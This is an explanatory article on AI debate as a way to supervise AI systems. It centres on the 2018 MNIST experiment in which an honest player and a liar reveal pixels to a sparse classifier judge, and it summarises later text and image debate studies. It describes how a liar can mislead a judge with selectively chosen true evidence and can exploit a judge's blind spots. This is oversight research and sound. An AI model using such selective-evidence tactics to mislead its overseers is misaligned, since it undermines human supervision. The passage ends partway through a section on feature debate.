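# AI debate experiments with images: from revealed pixels to vision-language models

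## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and why it was first tried on pictures

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two systems give competing answers to a question and argue for them before a judge, who picks the winner and may know far less than either system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. Most of their paper is theory. In its one machine-learning experiment, two programs that have the image of a handwritten digit uncover a few of its pixels, without using words, for a third program that does not have the image. A small number of researchers have since repeated the experiment, altered it, or replaced the silent programs with models that use language.

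### The supervision problem

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. For easy tasks the signal can be a demonstration: a person labels thousands of photographs, or guides a robot arm to a block, and the system learns to copy. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but a person can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Nobody could work its joints by hand, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks better. Chatbot developers use the same kind of signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

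Training on human feedback assumes that the rater can recognise a good output. A rater who cannot tell a true answer from a false one will reward answers that sound true, and training will then produce a model that sounds truthful whether or not it is. This problem grows as AI systems become more capable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that if AI matches or exceeds people on a wide range of tasks, people may be unable to judge its actions efficiently. Human feedback would then be less effective. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight.

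Debate starts from the observation that a flaw is often easier to recognise than to find. A person who could never find the error in a long argument may see it once someone points to the line. An AI system could therefore be trained to criticise answers as well as give them. But a criticism can also be wrong, and the person may not be able to tell, so the criticism may itself need criticising, and so on. Irving and colleagues extended this idea to two systems that respond to each other until the person has enough information to decide.

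### The debate game

In its simplest version the game has five steps.

1. Both players receive a question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks over the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which player wins.
5. One player's win is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

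Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge in step 4 to give the win to whichever player said the most useful true thing. The players improve by self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. The strongest Go and chess programs were trained the same way. The debates are for training, so afterwards a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without a debate.

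"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge may have felt certain about Bali before anyone mentioned passports. The players follow a single line of dispute instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, and a player who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali suggestion by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

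The game of Go illustrates why a judge might need to follow only one line of argument in a debate. A beginner cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. But the beginner can watch two very strong players finish the game and count the score. Because both players are strong, the one line they choose is evidence about the whole tree.

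Irving and colleagues gave this intuition a mathematical form by replacing the human judge with a fast, error-free checking procedure H that returns yes or no. On its own, H can settle only the questions q that it can compute directly. With one adviser, who supplies a supporting statement x, it can also settle questions whose answer is yes exactly when some x makes H(q, x) return yes. These questions form the class NP, which includes sudoku puzzles because they are slow to solve but quick to check. With an opponent as well, the condition becomes that there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) returns yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation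 takes.

Counting primes illustrates the gain. Suppose Alice announces how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. She splits it in two, he picks again, and they soon disagree about a single number. The judge has to do some additions and test whether that one number is prime. An honest Alice wins because all her counts are correct. "AI safety via debate" offers the result only as an analogy, since real judges make mistakes and real players lack the unlimited computing power the theorem assumes.

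In practice, debate relies on a claim about people and machines that no theorem proves, which Irving and colleagues state as "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that both players will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a player who lied would lose to one who exposed the lie. They say that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question, and they list ways it could fail. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Some true conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence added together, which a debate that follows a single line of argument handles poorly. A player much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot expose.

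The players must also be able to show the judge something that cannot be false, which matters a great deal for pictures. If two people argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails and nobody uncovers it, the judge cannot tell who is right, however long they argue.

Under the rules above, neither player has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Most experiments instead assign one player (the honest player) to argue for the true answer and the other (the liar) to argue for a false one, then count how often the honest player wins. If the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy in that game, and a system that learned to play it perfectly would end up honest.

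### From "thinks better" to "knows more"

Two problems prevented a direct test of debate in 2018. Debate needs systems that can argue, and the dialogue models of the time were far from human performance. It also needs players more capable than their judge, and existing systems were mostly weaker than people. Irving and colleagues worked around the second problem by giving the players information that the judge could not see and limiting how much of it they could pass on. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more".

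Using simple images dealt with the first obstacle because the players need no language beyond naming what the image shows. They then argue by revealing parts of it. In its blog post accompanying the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI compared the full image to information on a scale that no person could take in, and each revealed pixel to one point in a spoken argument. Pixels also meet the coin condition, since the rules can guarantee that whatever a player uncovers is really in the image.

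A few terms recur in all of these experiments, and an example explains most of them. Suppose two people are looking at a holiday photograph on a phone, and a third person, the judge, can't see the screen. One of the two says the dark shape on the beach is a seal, the other says it is a dog, and the judge has to decide who is right. The information gap is the difference between what the two can see and what the judge can see. Now suppose the two cover the screen with a card that has a few pinholes in it and show it to the judge. The card works as a mask, which in the experiments means the set of pixels (or small square cells) that the judge receives, with everything else blanked out. Everything the judge sees through the holes is really in the photograph, but whoever made the holes chose which parts to show.

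In the pixel experiments, a classifier takes the third person's role. A classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and answers with the class that has the highest logit. For the beach photograph, it might compute 3.4 for seal, 2.1 for dog and −0.5 for rock, and so answer seal. A sparse classifier has learned to classify images from a handful of visible pixels or cells.

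Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to convince the judge of an answer. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy and assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a bad case of RLHF in which the human cannot trust the expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's reply is in a similar position to the judge. A chatbot may well be right more than half the time, however.

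### Hidden text, and the return to images

Once language models could argue, most researchers kept the information gap but replaced the picture with a text. Michael and colleagues had people, many of them from New York University's debate team, argue over questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could support a claim with short word-for-word quotations, which served the same purpose as the revealed pixels and could show at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports an advantage for debate with language models as the experts and the passage again hidden from the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael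 (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates about long passages. Images remained a minor line of work, with a few repeats of the pixel game and, from the mid-2020s, debates between models that can describe a picture in words.

The main doubt about all of this work, on text and on images, is whether hidden information is a fair stand-in for greater ability. Hiding information keeps an important part of the original problem, because the judge cannot check the answer alone and depends on players who may mislead. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it leaves the judge's ability to reason intact, whereas a person overseeing a far more capable system may fail to follow the argument even with all the facts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak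 LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called the judge in the hidden-passage experiments "artificially" limited for this reason, and argued that the gap should come from differences in skill as well.

They ran nine question-answering tasks with language models in every role. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, judges did better after a debate than when they answered unaided. When nothing was hidden and the judge was a somewhat weaker model, debate gave a small advantage or none. Part of the gain in hidden-information experiments may therefore come from the judge learning some of the missing material, which would help even without a debate.

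More recent text experiments no longer hide a passage from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer but has trouble checking them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong language model argue both sides of little-known scientific and technical subjects to non-expert judges. By design, about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges. This is some evidence that debate can help people even when no source is hidden from them, at least on factual questions with two answers to choose from. Nearly all the image experiments rely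 on an information gap, so they don't test this directly.

Image experiments are useful for a different question: what must the judge be able to check before lying becomes harder than refuting a lie? With a picture, the experimenter can set this exactly, and the designs so far fall into four kinds. In the pixel game of 2018, and in reruns such as *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the judge sees true pixels and hears no arguments. The only false statement a player can make about the picture is to name the wrong class, so a liar has to mislead by choosing which true pixels to show. Irving and colleagues also sketched a game for people, using a photograph of a cat or a dog, in which the players talk freely, may lie in every sentence, and can each reveal a single true pixel. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models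 (models that take images and text and answer in text) argue about an image before a judge model that reads only text. The judge cannot check any pixels, which makes this design the closest of the four to the uncovered coin. In *Debate with Images*, the debaters support what they say by marking parts of the image, and the aim is to catch a model that has understood a picture correctly but describes it misleadingly.

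## The 2018 game in which two players reveal pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues ran their pixel experiment on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits that researchers have long used to test image classifiers. Each image is a 28-by-28 grid of pixels showing a pale digit from 0 to 9 on a black background. Each pixel has a brightness value, with zero for black. A classifier that sees all 784 pixels can name nearly every digit correctly, but the judge in the experiment sees only four or six, which makes the task hard.

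Irving and colleagues first trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. They then stopped training it, had the honest player and the liar choose the pixels, and counted how often the judge sided with the honest player.

### The judge

The judge is a convolutional neural network, an image classifier that slides small filters across a picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Irving and colleagues copied its design from a beginner's tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and changed only the input. The tutorial's code, *cnn_mnist.py* (2016), builds the network in five steps.

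1. A convolutional layer applies 32 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels. It pads the edges of the image so that the output keeps its size of 28 by 28.
2. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each block of 2 by 2, which shrinks the grid to 14 by 14.
3. A second convolutional layer applies 64 filters of 5 by 5, and a second pooling layer shrinks the grid to 7 by 7.
4. A dense layer of 1,024 units takes in all 3,136 values from the previous step (7 × 7 × 64). During training, the code switches off a random 40% of these units at each step, a technique called dropout, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them.
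5. A final layer turns the 1,024 values into ten logits, one for each digit.

The two convolutional layers and the dense layer also replace every negative value with zero.

The tutorial's network takes in one grid, the brightness of each pixel, while the judge takes in two. The first has a 1 at every revealed pixel, the second has the brightness of those pixels, and both have a 0 everywhere else. The extra grid adds 800 weights to the first layer, out of about 3.3 million in the whole network. Since the players may reveal only nonzero pixels, the brightness grid alone is enough, in principle, to work out which pixels they have revealed. But a very faint pixel has a brightness close to zero, and the first grid marks it as clearly as a bright one. If the players could also reveal black pixels, the judge would need the first grid to tell them from hidden pixels, since both would be 0 in the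 second.

Irving and colleagues trained one judge for games of six pixels and another for games of four. For each training image, the program picked that many nonzero pixels at random, blanked out the rest, and adjusted the network towards the correct label. It picked new pixels every time an image came round again. The six-pixel judge trained on 30,000 batches of 128 images and the four-pixel judge on 50,000. If all 60,000 training images were in use, each image came round about 64 times in the first case and 107 times in the second. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, was Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. (The tutorial uses plain gradient descent and 20,000 batches of 100, so anyone rebuilding the judge should take the layers from the tutorial and the training settings from the paper.)

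On random pixels the six-pixel judge named 59.4% of digits correctly and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. Guessing blindly would give about 10%.

The judge was then frozen, so it did not learn from the debates it decided. Irving and colleagues considered training the judge and the players together but thought this would make a particularly bad test. To learn from a debate, the judge would need someone to tell it which player had been right, and debate is meant for questions where nobody can do that. The frozen judge had learned from true labels, but only on random pixels and before any debate took place, so it never trained on pixels that a player had picked to mislead it.

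### The rules of play

One six-pixel game runs as follows.

1. Both players receive the full image of a digit from the test set. The judge receives nothing yet.
2. The honest player claims the true digit. The liar claims a false one.
3. The players take turns to reveal one nonzero pixel each, until each has revealed three.
4. The judge computes its ten logits from the six revealed pixels.
5. The player whose digit has the higher logit wins. The other eight logits do not count.

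The four-pixel game is the same except that each player reveals two pixels. In both games a player chooses only the position of a pixel, and the image determines its brightness. The judge's two input grids don't show who revealed which pixel or in what order, so two games that end with the same six pixels and the same two claims have the same winner.

In their blog post, Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the image shows a 5. The liar, Alice, claims that it is a 6, and the honest player, Bob, claims that it is a 5. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom. The pixels are genuine, but they suggest a 6, which also has a rounded bowl there. Bob replies with pixels in the top right corner, where the 5 has the end of its horizontal bar. Most 6s in MNIST have nothing in that corner. After seeing all six pixels, the judge chooses 5 and Bob wins.

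The image differs most obviously from a 6 at the lower left, where a 6 has a stroke that closes the loop and a 5 usually has a gap. The rules allow players to reveal only nonzero pixels, so Bob cannot show the gap, which is black, and Alice has no stroke there to show. Bob has to win by revealing something that a 6 would lack, which he can do in this image. Irving and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because they think an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. That is why six pixels chosen half honestly and half dishonestly can inform the judge better than six random ones.

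The liar sometimes wins. In the paper's sample games, the judge mistook one 5 for a 3, another for a 9, and several digits for an 8. These games are a poor guide to how often the liar wins, because the authors picked equal numbers of wins and losses.

### How the players choose their pixels

A search program chooses each of Alice's and Bob's moves by trying many possible continuations of the game and running the judge on each to see who would win. Neither player is trained.

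Trying every continuation would take far too long. An average MNIST digit has about 150 nonzero pixels, which gives 150 choices for the first move, 149 for the second and so on, or roughly 10 trillion different six-pixel games on one image. Before each move, the program therefore runs Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations and spends more of its samples on the moves that have gone well so far. Programs that play Go use the same method.

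1. Starting from the pixels already on show, the program picks a pixel for the player whose turn it is, then one for the opponent, and so on down to a leaf, the end of one branch of the tree. This is one rollout.
2. The judge evaluates the pixels revealed at the leaf, which settles who wins that rollout.
3. The program goes back over the moves it made on the way down and updates two numbers for each of them, how many rollouts have passed through the move and how well they turned out.
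4. After 10,000 rollouts, the player reveals the pixel that the most rollouts have tried.

The paper does not specify whether a leaf is always a finished game, but that reading makes the most sense because each judge trained on masks of a single size, either six pixels or four.

In the first step the program needs a rule for picking pixels. A rule that always took the pixel with the best record so far might settle too early on a move that had been lucky in its first few rollouts. A rule that treated all pixels alike would waste most of the rollouts on bad ones. To balance the two, the program adds a bonus for pixels that it has seldom tried:

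U(s, a) = c_puct × P × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the current position, meaning the pixels revealed so far and whose turn it is, and a is the pixel the program is considering. N(s, a) counts how many rollouts have already chosen a in this position. Σ_b N(s, b) adds these counts over every pixel b the player could choose, giving the total number of rollouts that have moved on from this position. P is a starting weight for how promising a move looks before any rollout has tried it. Irving and colleagues give every pixel the same weight, 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels. The constant c_puct, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the program favours exploring. When several pixels tie, the program picks among them at random.

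The formula, U(s, a), comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero picks the move with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average result of all the rollouts that have chosen a in position s. The debate paper gives the rule as maximising U alone. Taken literally, this would always choose the least-tried pixel and ignore who had been winning. Anyone rebuilding the experiment should include Q, calculated at each position from the side of the player whose turn it is, so that the search picks good moves for both Alice and Bob.

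For example, if an image has 150 nonzero pixels, P is 1/150. At a position that 900 rollouts have passed through, the bonus for each pixel is √900/150, or 0.2, divided by one more than the number of times the program has tried it. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, a pixel with 52 wins from 100 tries scores 0.52 plus a bonus of about 0.002. A pixel with 2 wins from 4 tries scores 0.50 plus 0.04, which is higher, so the program tries it next. If that pixel keeps losing, its average will fall and the program will choose other pixels. As the program tries a pixel more often, the bonus shrinks and the score depends mostly on the average.

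For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a neural network to supply a separate value of P for every move and to estimate who is ahead in an unfinished game. The digit game lasts only four or six moves, so Irving and colleagues could search it without such a network. They used 10,000 rollouts per move, compared with 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training games.

The search is stronger near the end of the game, when the players are close to perfect, than at the start, when they are only approximately good. A player choosing the sixth pixel of a 150-pixel digit has only 145 moves left to check, and 10,000 rollouts can cover all of them. Before the first pixel, there are 22,350 possible combinations of an opening move and a reply, too many for 10,000 rollouts to try each one.

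Both players search using the judge itself, on the same test images that count towards the results. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling the limit in which the players make no generalisation error, meaning the mistakes a trained system makes on examples unlike those it learned from. The players avoid such mistakes by searching each image afresh, but the judge can still make them because it was not trained on these images. Searching with the judge also gives the liar a good deal of power, because it can test thousands of masks on the judge before committing to a pixel. A liar that had to guess how the judge would react might never find the judge's blind spots.

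### Naming the lie in advance

In step 2 of the rules, the liar has to name a false digit before play begins and keep to it, which the paper calls precommitment. Irving and colleagues also ran the game without precommitment. In that version, the judge answers with the digit that has the highest of all ten logits, and the liar wins if that answer is any digit except the true one.

Suppose the six pixels from a picture of a 5 give a logit of 2.1 for 5, 1.4 for 6 and 2.6 for 3, with every other digit lower. If the liar has named 6, the honest player wins, because 2.1 is more than 1.4. Without precommitment, the liar wins with the same pixels, because the judge's answer is 3.

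Precommitment also lets the honest player target a specific lie. In the game with Alice and Bob, Bob knows that he has to rule out a 6, so he can use all three of his pixels on the top right corner. If Alice hadn't named a digit, those pixels might have helped her, since a bar at the top and a curve at the bottom also fit a 3. With precommitment, the honest player can use a different strategy against each lie, instead of needing a single strategy that keeps the true digit ahead of all nine others. Any strategy that wins without precommitment also wins with it, so under perfect play precommitment can't lower the honest player's win rate.

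Irving and colleagues regard the version with precommitment as the proper test because it holds a player to its opening answer, as the holiday debate does. They include the other version for illustration. They also link precommitment to why short debates can work in theory. Once a player has declared its argument, the opponent has fewer possible arguments to cover.

The liar may name any false digit, and a good liar would choose the one most likely to succeed on that image. To model this, Irving and colleagues played nine games on every image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded. For example, if the digit is a 5 and Bob wins when Alice claims it is a 6 but loses when she claims it is a 3, the image counts as a win for Alice.

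Counting in this way is slightly unfair to the honest player, because the search breaks ties at random and samples only some of the continuations. The same game can therefore end differently on a second run, and the liar gets the best of nine such results. For example, if the honest player would beat each of the nine lies 98% of the time and the games were independent, it would win all nine only about 83% of the time (0.98⁹).

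To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played each lie three times, with different random seeds (the starting numbers from which a program generates its random choices), and took the mean. They do not give the arithmetic in detail. On the most direct reading, an image's score is the lowest of its nine means, so one unlucky game lowers the honest player's score for that image by a third instead of to zero. The correction raises the honest player's win rate only slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four. Three runs cannot remove the noise completely, so it probably still favours the liar a little in the corrected figures.

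Most of the computation in reproducing the experiment comes from the repeated games. Each image needs 27 games (nine lies, three seeds each) for each order of play. With six moves a game and 10,000 rollouts a move, the six-pixel version takes about 32 billion rollouts to cover the whole test set in both orders. Storing the judge's outputs for repeated masks would reduce the computation.

### The results

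The judge's accuracy on random pixels is the baseline, and the last two columns give the share of test images on which the honest player wins.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean of both orders | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
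| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean of both orders | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues' main result is that debate with precommitment reached a mean accuracy of 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, compared with 59.4% and 48.2% for the judge alone. These figures do not measure quite the same task, because the judge chooses among ten digits on its own but between two in the precommitted debate.

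In every row, the honest player wins more often than the judge is right on random pixels. The margin is smallest in the four-pixel game without precommitment when the honest player moves first, where it wins 51.0% of the time, 2.8 points above the baseline. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images makes each percentage in the table uncertain by about one point at most, so even the smallest margin is unlikely to be due to that choice. This calculation does not account for differences between trained judges, and a newly trained judge might give somewhat different numbers.

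Precommitment raises the honest player's mean win rate by 25.5 points with four pixels and by 14.5 with six. It also makes the number of pixels matter much less. Going from six pixels to four lowers the judge's accuracy on random pixels by 11.2 points and the honest player's win rate without precommitment by 14.7 points. With precommitment, the win rate falls by only 3.7 points. One likely reason is that two well-chosen pixels can often rule out a single named digit but seldom nine.

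### Why it helps to move second

In every version of the game, the honest player does better when the liar moves first. With precommitment, the difference is about 3 points for both four and six pixels. Without precommitment, it is 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six.

Irving and colleagues argue that moving second can never hurt a player under perfect play. Suppose the honest player has a winning strategy for some image when it moves first, but now has to move second. The liar opens with a pixel. The honest player ignores it and reveals the pixel it would have opened with. After the liar reveals a second pixel, the honest player responds to the liar's first one, as if that had been the reply to its own opening. It continues this way, always one move behind, until the liar's last pixel becomes the final reply in the imagined game. The revealed pixels are then the same as in a game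 that the honest player wins by moving first. The judge's input doesn't record the order of the moves, so the honest player wins this game too.

The argument still holds if the liar has already revealed a pixel that the strategy calls for. The honest player then has a spare move. It can reveal any other pixel and treat that one as the liar's reply, because a winning strategy works against every reply. The liar can do the same when it moves second.

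This proves that moving second is at least as good as moving first, but not how much better it is. The advantage probably comes from having the last move. The player who reveals the final pixel can see all the others, can check every remaining option with the judge, and faces no reply. Without precommitment, a liar who moves last can push up whichever of the nine false digits is closest to overtaking the true one. A liar who has named a digit in advance can only use the last pixel to help that digit, which would explain why the order matters so much less in the precommitted game. A supervisor running a real debate would not know which player was honest, and so could not arrange for that player to move second. The mean of the two orders is therefore the most useful figure in the table.

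## What the 2018 accuracy gain shows and what it does not

Irving and colleagues write that, in the six-pixel game, debate with precommitment turns a 59.4% accurate judge into an 88.9% accurate debate. The two percentages come from different procedures, so the gain means something narrower than an increase in how often the judge names the digit correctly.

### Whether the two percentages share a scale

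In a debate with precommitment, the judge only compares two logits, so random guessing would be right half the time. Much of the accuracy gain might therefore come from asking the judge an easier question.

The scoring removes this advantage by counting an image for the honest player only if none of the nine possible lies succeeds. If the players showed the judge the same six pixels in all nine games, the judge would compute the same ten logits each time. The true digit would win all nine games exactly when its logit was the highest of the ten, which is also when the judge would name the digit correctly on its own. The two ways of scoring would therefore give the same number, and a judge that ranked the digits at random would score 10% under either. Irving and colleagues do not discuss the level of chance, so this is an inference from the design of the game.

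The same rule makes 88.9% a strict measure of the honest player's performance, because the liar needs only one of its nine lies to work. Suppose each lie is counted as a separate game. If exactly one lie succeeded on each image that the honest player lost, the honest player lost only 1.2% of the games (11.1% divided by nine). If all nine succeeded, it lost 11.1%. Leaving aside noise in the search, it therefore won between 88.9% and 98.8% of the separate games. The 88.9% is not directly comparable to the 84% accuracy of human judges in the debates about science-fiction stories, because those debates set the true answer against one false answer, so guessing would score 50%.

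### Where the gain comes from

The judge's 59.4% accuracy is for random pixels, while in a debate the players choose the pixels. That choice is one source of the gain. The other is that the honest player may show the judge a different set of pixels against each lie.

The 88.9% is the success rate of a set of nine debates, and there need not be any single mask from which the judge could name the digit. Suppose the image shows a 5. Against a liar who claims a 6, the revealed pixels might give logits of 2.0 for 5, 1.1 for 6 and 2.3 for 9. Against a liar who claims a 9, other pixels might give 1.8 for 5, 0.9 for 9 and 2.2 for 6. The honest player wins both games because 5 scores higher than the liar's digit, but a judge choosing among all ten digits would not have answered 5 on either mask.

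The version without precommitment helps to separate the two sources of the gain, because the true digit must then beat all nine rivals on one mask. Going from random pixels to contested ones adds 15.0 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, and the rest of the gain comes from letting the honest player answer each lie separately. The mean win rates without precommitment, 74.4% and 59.7%, are therefore the figures to use for assessing how much better the judge classifies digits when two opponents choose its evidence. The larger figures with precommitment measure how often the truth can win against any single named rival.

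That second question is more relevant to debate as a training method, since a supervisor would normally have two claims to compare, but the experiment covers only part of it. Ten digits make 45 possible pairs of claims, and Irving and colleagues played only the nine that include the true digit. On about 89% of images, the true digit beats every other digit, so a player can do no better than to name it. On the rest, at least one false digit beats the true one, but another false digit might beat that one, and the experiment does not show which digit two players would settle on if both were free to choose.

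### Why lies about 8 and 9 succeed

Irving and colleagues plotted the six-pixel judge's errors by true digit and mistaken choice, in one grid for random pixels and another for debates. With random pixels, the errors show no obvious pattern. After debates, the lies that beat the honest player concentrate on 8 and 9, and it is particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 is an 8 or that a 4 is a 9.

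Irving and colleagues call this a likely artifact of the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player could prove that a digit is not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rule forbids it. The shapes of the digits make this plausible. An 8 is roughly a 5 with two more strokes, at the upper right and the lower left, so nearly every white pixel of a 5 could belong to an 8. Similarly, one more stroke across the top of an open 4 makes a 9. If instead the digit is an 8 and the liar claims a 5, the honest player can reveal a white pixel at the lower left, which counts heavily against the 5. The rule therefore hurts the honest player mainly when the false digit contains the true one, and 8 contains more of the other digits than any other digit does.

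Another possible explanation is that the judge leans towards 8 when in doubt, but its errors on random pixels show no such preference. Irving and colleagues did not test their own explanation by letting players reveal black pixels. The result of such a test is hard to predict because the liar could use black pixels too. For example, if the lower loop of an 8 doesn't quite close, the liar could reveal a black pixel in the gap as evidence for a 3. If Irving and colleagues' explanation is right, part of the 11.1% comes from the ban on revealing black pixels, and the honest player might do better without it.

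### What the experiment simplified

Irving and colleagues call their work "only a basic experiment" in the paper and "quite preliminary" in their blog post. Several of their simplifications affect what we can conclude from the 88.9% accuracy.

Irving and colleagues assigned the honest player the true digit rather than training it to be honest. Whether debate training would produce an honest AI system depends on whether it reaches optimal play, and they describe how it might fall short. Both players could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

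Both players ran the same search rather than learning to debate, so they were about equally strong, as debate requires. Two copies of one trained system should also be equal in general ability, but the system may be worse at refuting lies than at telling them. The pixel game can't test this.

The judge learned from correctly labelled digits before any debate took place. Defending those labels as a stand-in for a human judge's general competence relies on a loose analogy. The digit judge answers the original question itself, from six pixels at once, and it could do so only because its training covered exactly that question, whereas the judge in the prime-counting debate never has to estimate how many primes there are. The liar's search for masks that fool the digit judge is also close to a search for adversarial examples, inputs tuned to make a classifier fail, which Irving and colleagues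 say debate does not attempt to address. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports that a judge trained only on random masks is systematically exploitable on selected ones. Researchers disagree about whether to train the judge on debates instead.

The players knew more than the judge but did not reason better. Irving and colleagues chose a task that is not beyond human abilities, so the experiment can't show whether a judge could follow an argument that it could not have worked out for itself. It also doesn't test the PSPACE theorem, in which the judge's checking procedure makes no errors and the right answer is by construction the outcome of perfect play. In the digit game, the right answer is the digit that someone wrote, and perfect play may or may not lead to it. The 88.9% accuracy is an estimate of how often it does.

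The experiment also involved no language and no human. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described the judge as "just a classifier trained to do a bad job at MNIST" and said that in the game "each pixel is the argument". A pixel is an odd argument because it cannot be false, the opponent cannot rebut it, and it implies nothing that either player must later defend. Irving also said that debate in natural language matters more, because people use language to discuss abstract and moral questions. The classifier's verdict doesn't depend on prior beliefs about the picture, so the experiment also can't show how far a person's existing beliefs would distort the verdict.

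Finally, random pixels are an easy baseline, since almost any sensible way of choosing evidence would beat them. In the 2026 rerun, which divides each image into 36 cells, a judge that sees four random cells of an MNIST digit is right 60.59% of the time, while a judge that sees the best four cells for each image is right 99.24% of the time. Beating random choice therefore does not show that the gain came from the contest between two players. Showing that would have required a comparison with a single adviser, which later work made.

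Two separate scores would also have been more informative than a single win rate. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) discusses a relative of the pixel game, the Merlin-Arthur classifier, in which a prover called Merlin chooses the features that a classifier called Arthur sees. A cooperative Merlin tries to convince Arthur of the right class, and an adversarial Merlin tries to make Arthur accept an image that does not belong to the class. Completeness is the probability that the cooperative Merlin succeeds, and soundness is the probability that the adversarial one fails. Together they distinguish a judge that rejects good evidence from one that is too easily fooled. In the debate, both players add pixels to the same mask, and the win rate combines both faults.

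### How true evidence can mislead

Every pixel that the liar reveals is genuine, yet the liar wins on about one image in nine. Some of those wins may be due to the neural network's mistakes, but selected evidence can mislead even a judge that makes no mistakes in its calculations. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with feature debate, a mathematical model inspired by the pixel game.

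1. A world is an endless list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. In the digit game the world would be an image and the features its pixels.
2. A question asks for the value of some function f of the world, again between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. Both players see the whole world. They announce their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
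4. A random draw decides who starts, and the players take turns to reveal one feature each until each has revealed N.
5. The judge knows how probable every possible world is. It computes f̂, the average value of f over all the worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by their probability.
6. Player 1 scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and player 2 scores the same number with the opposite sign. The player whose answer is closer to f̂ wins.

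The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of f. Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out lies about features because the opponent could point to the false claim and the judge could check it, so lying would not help.

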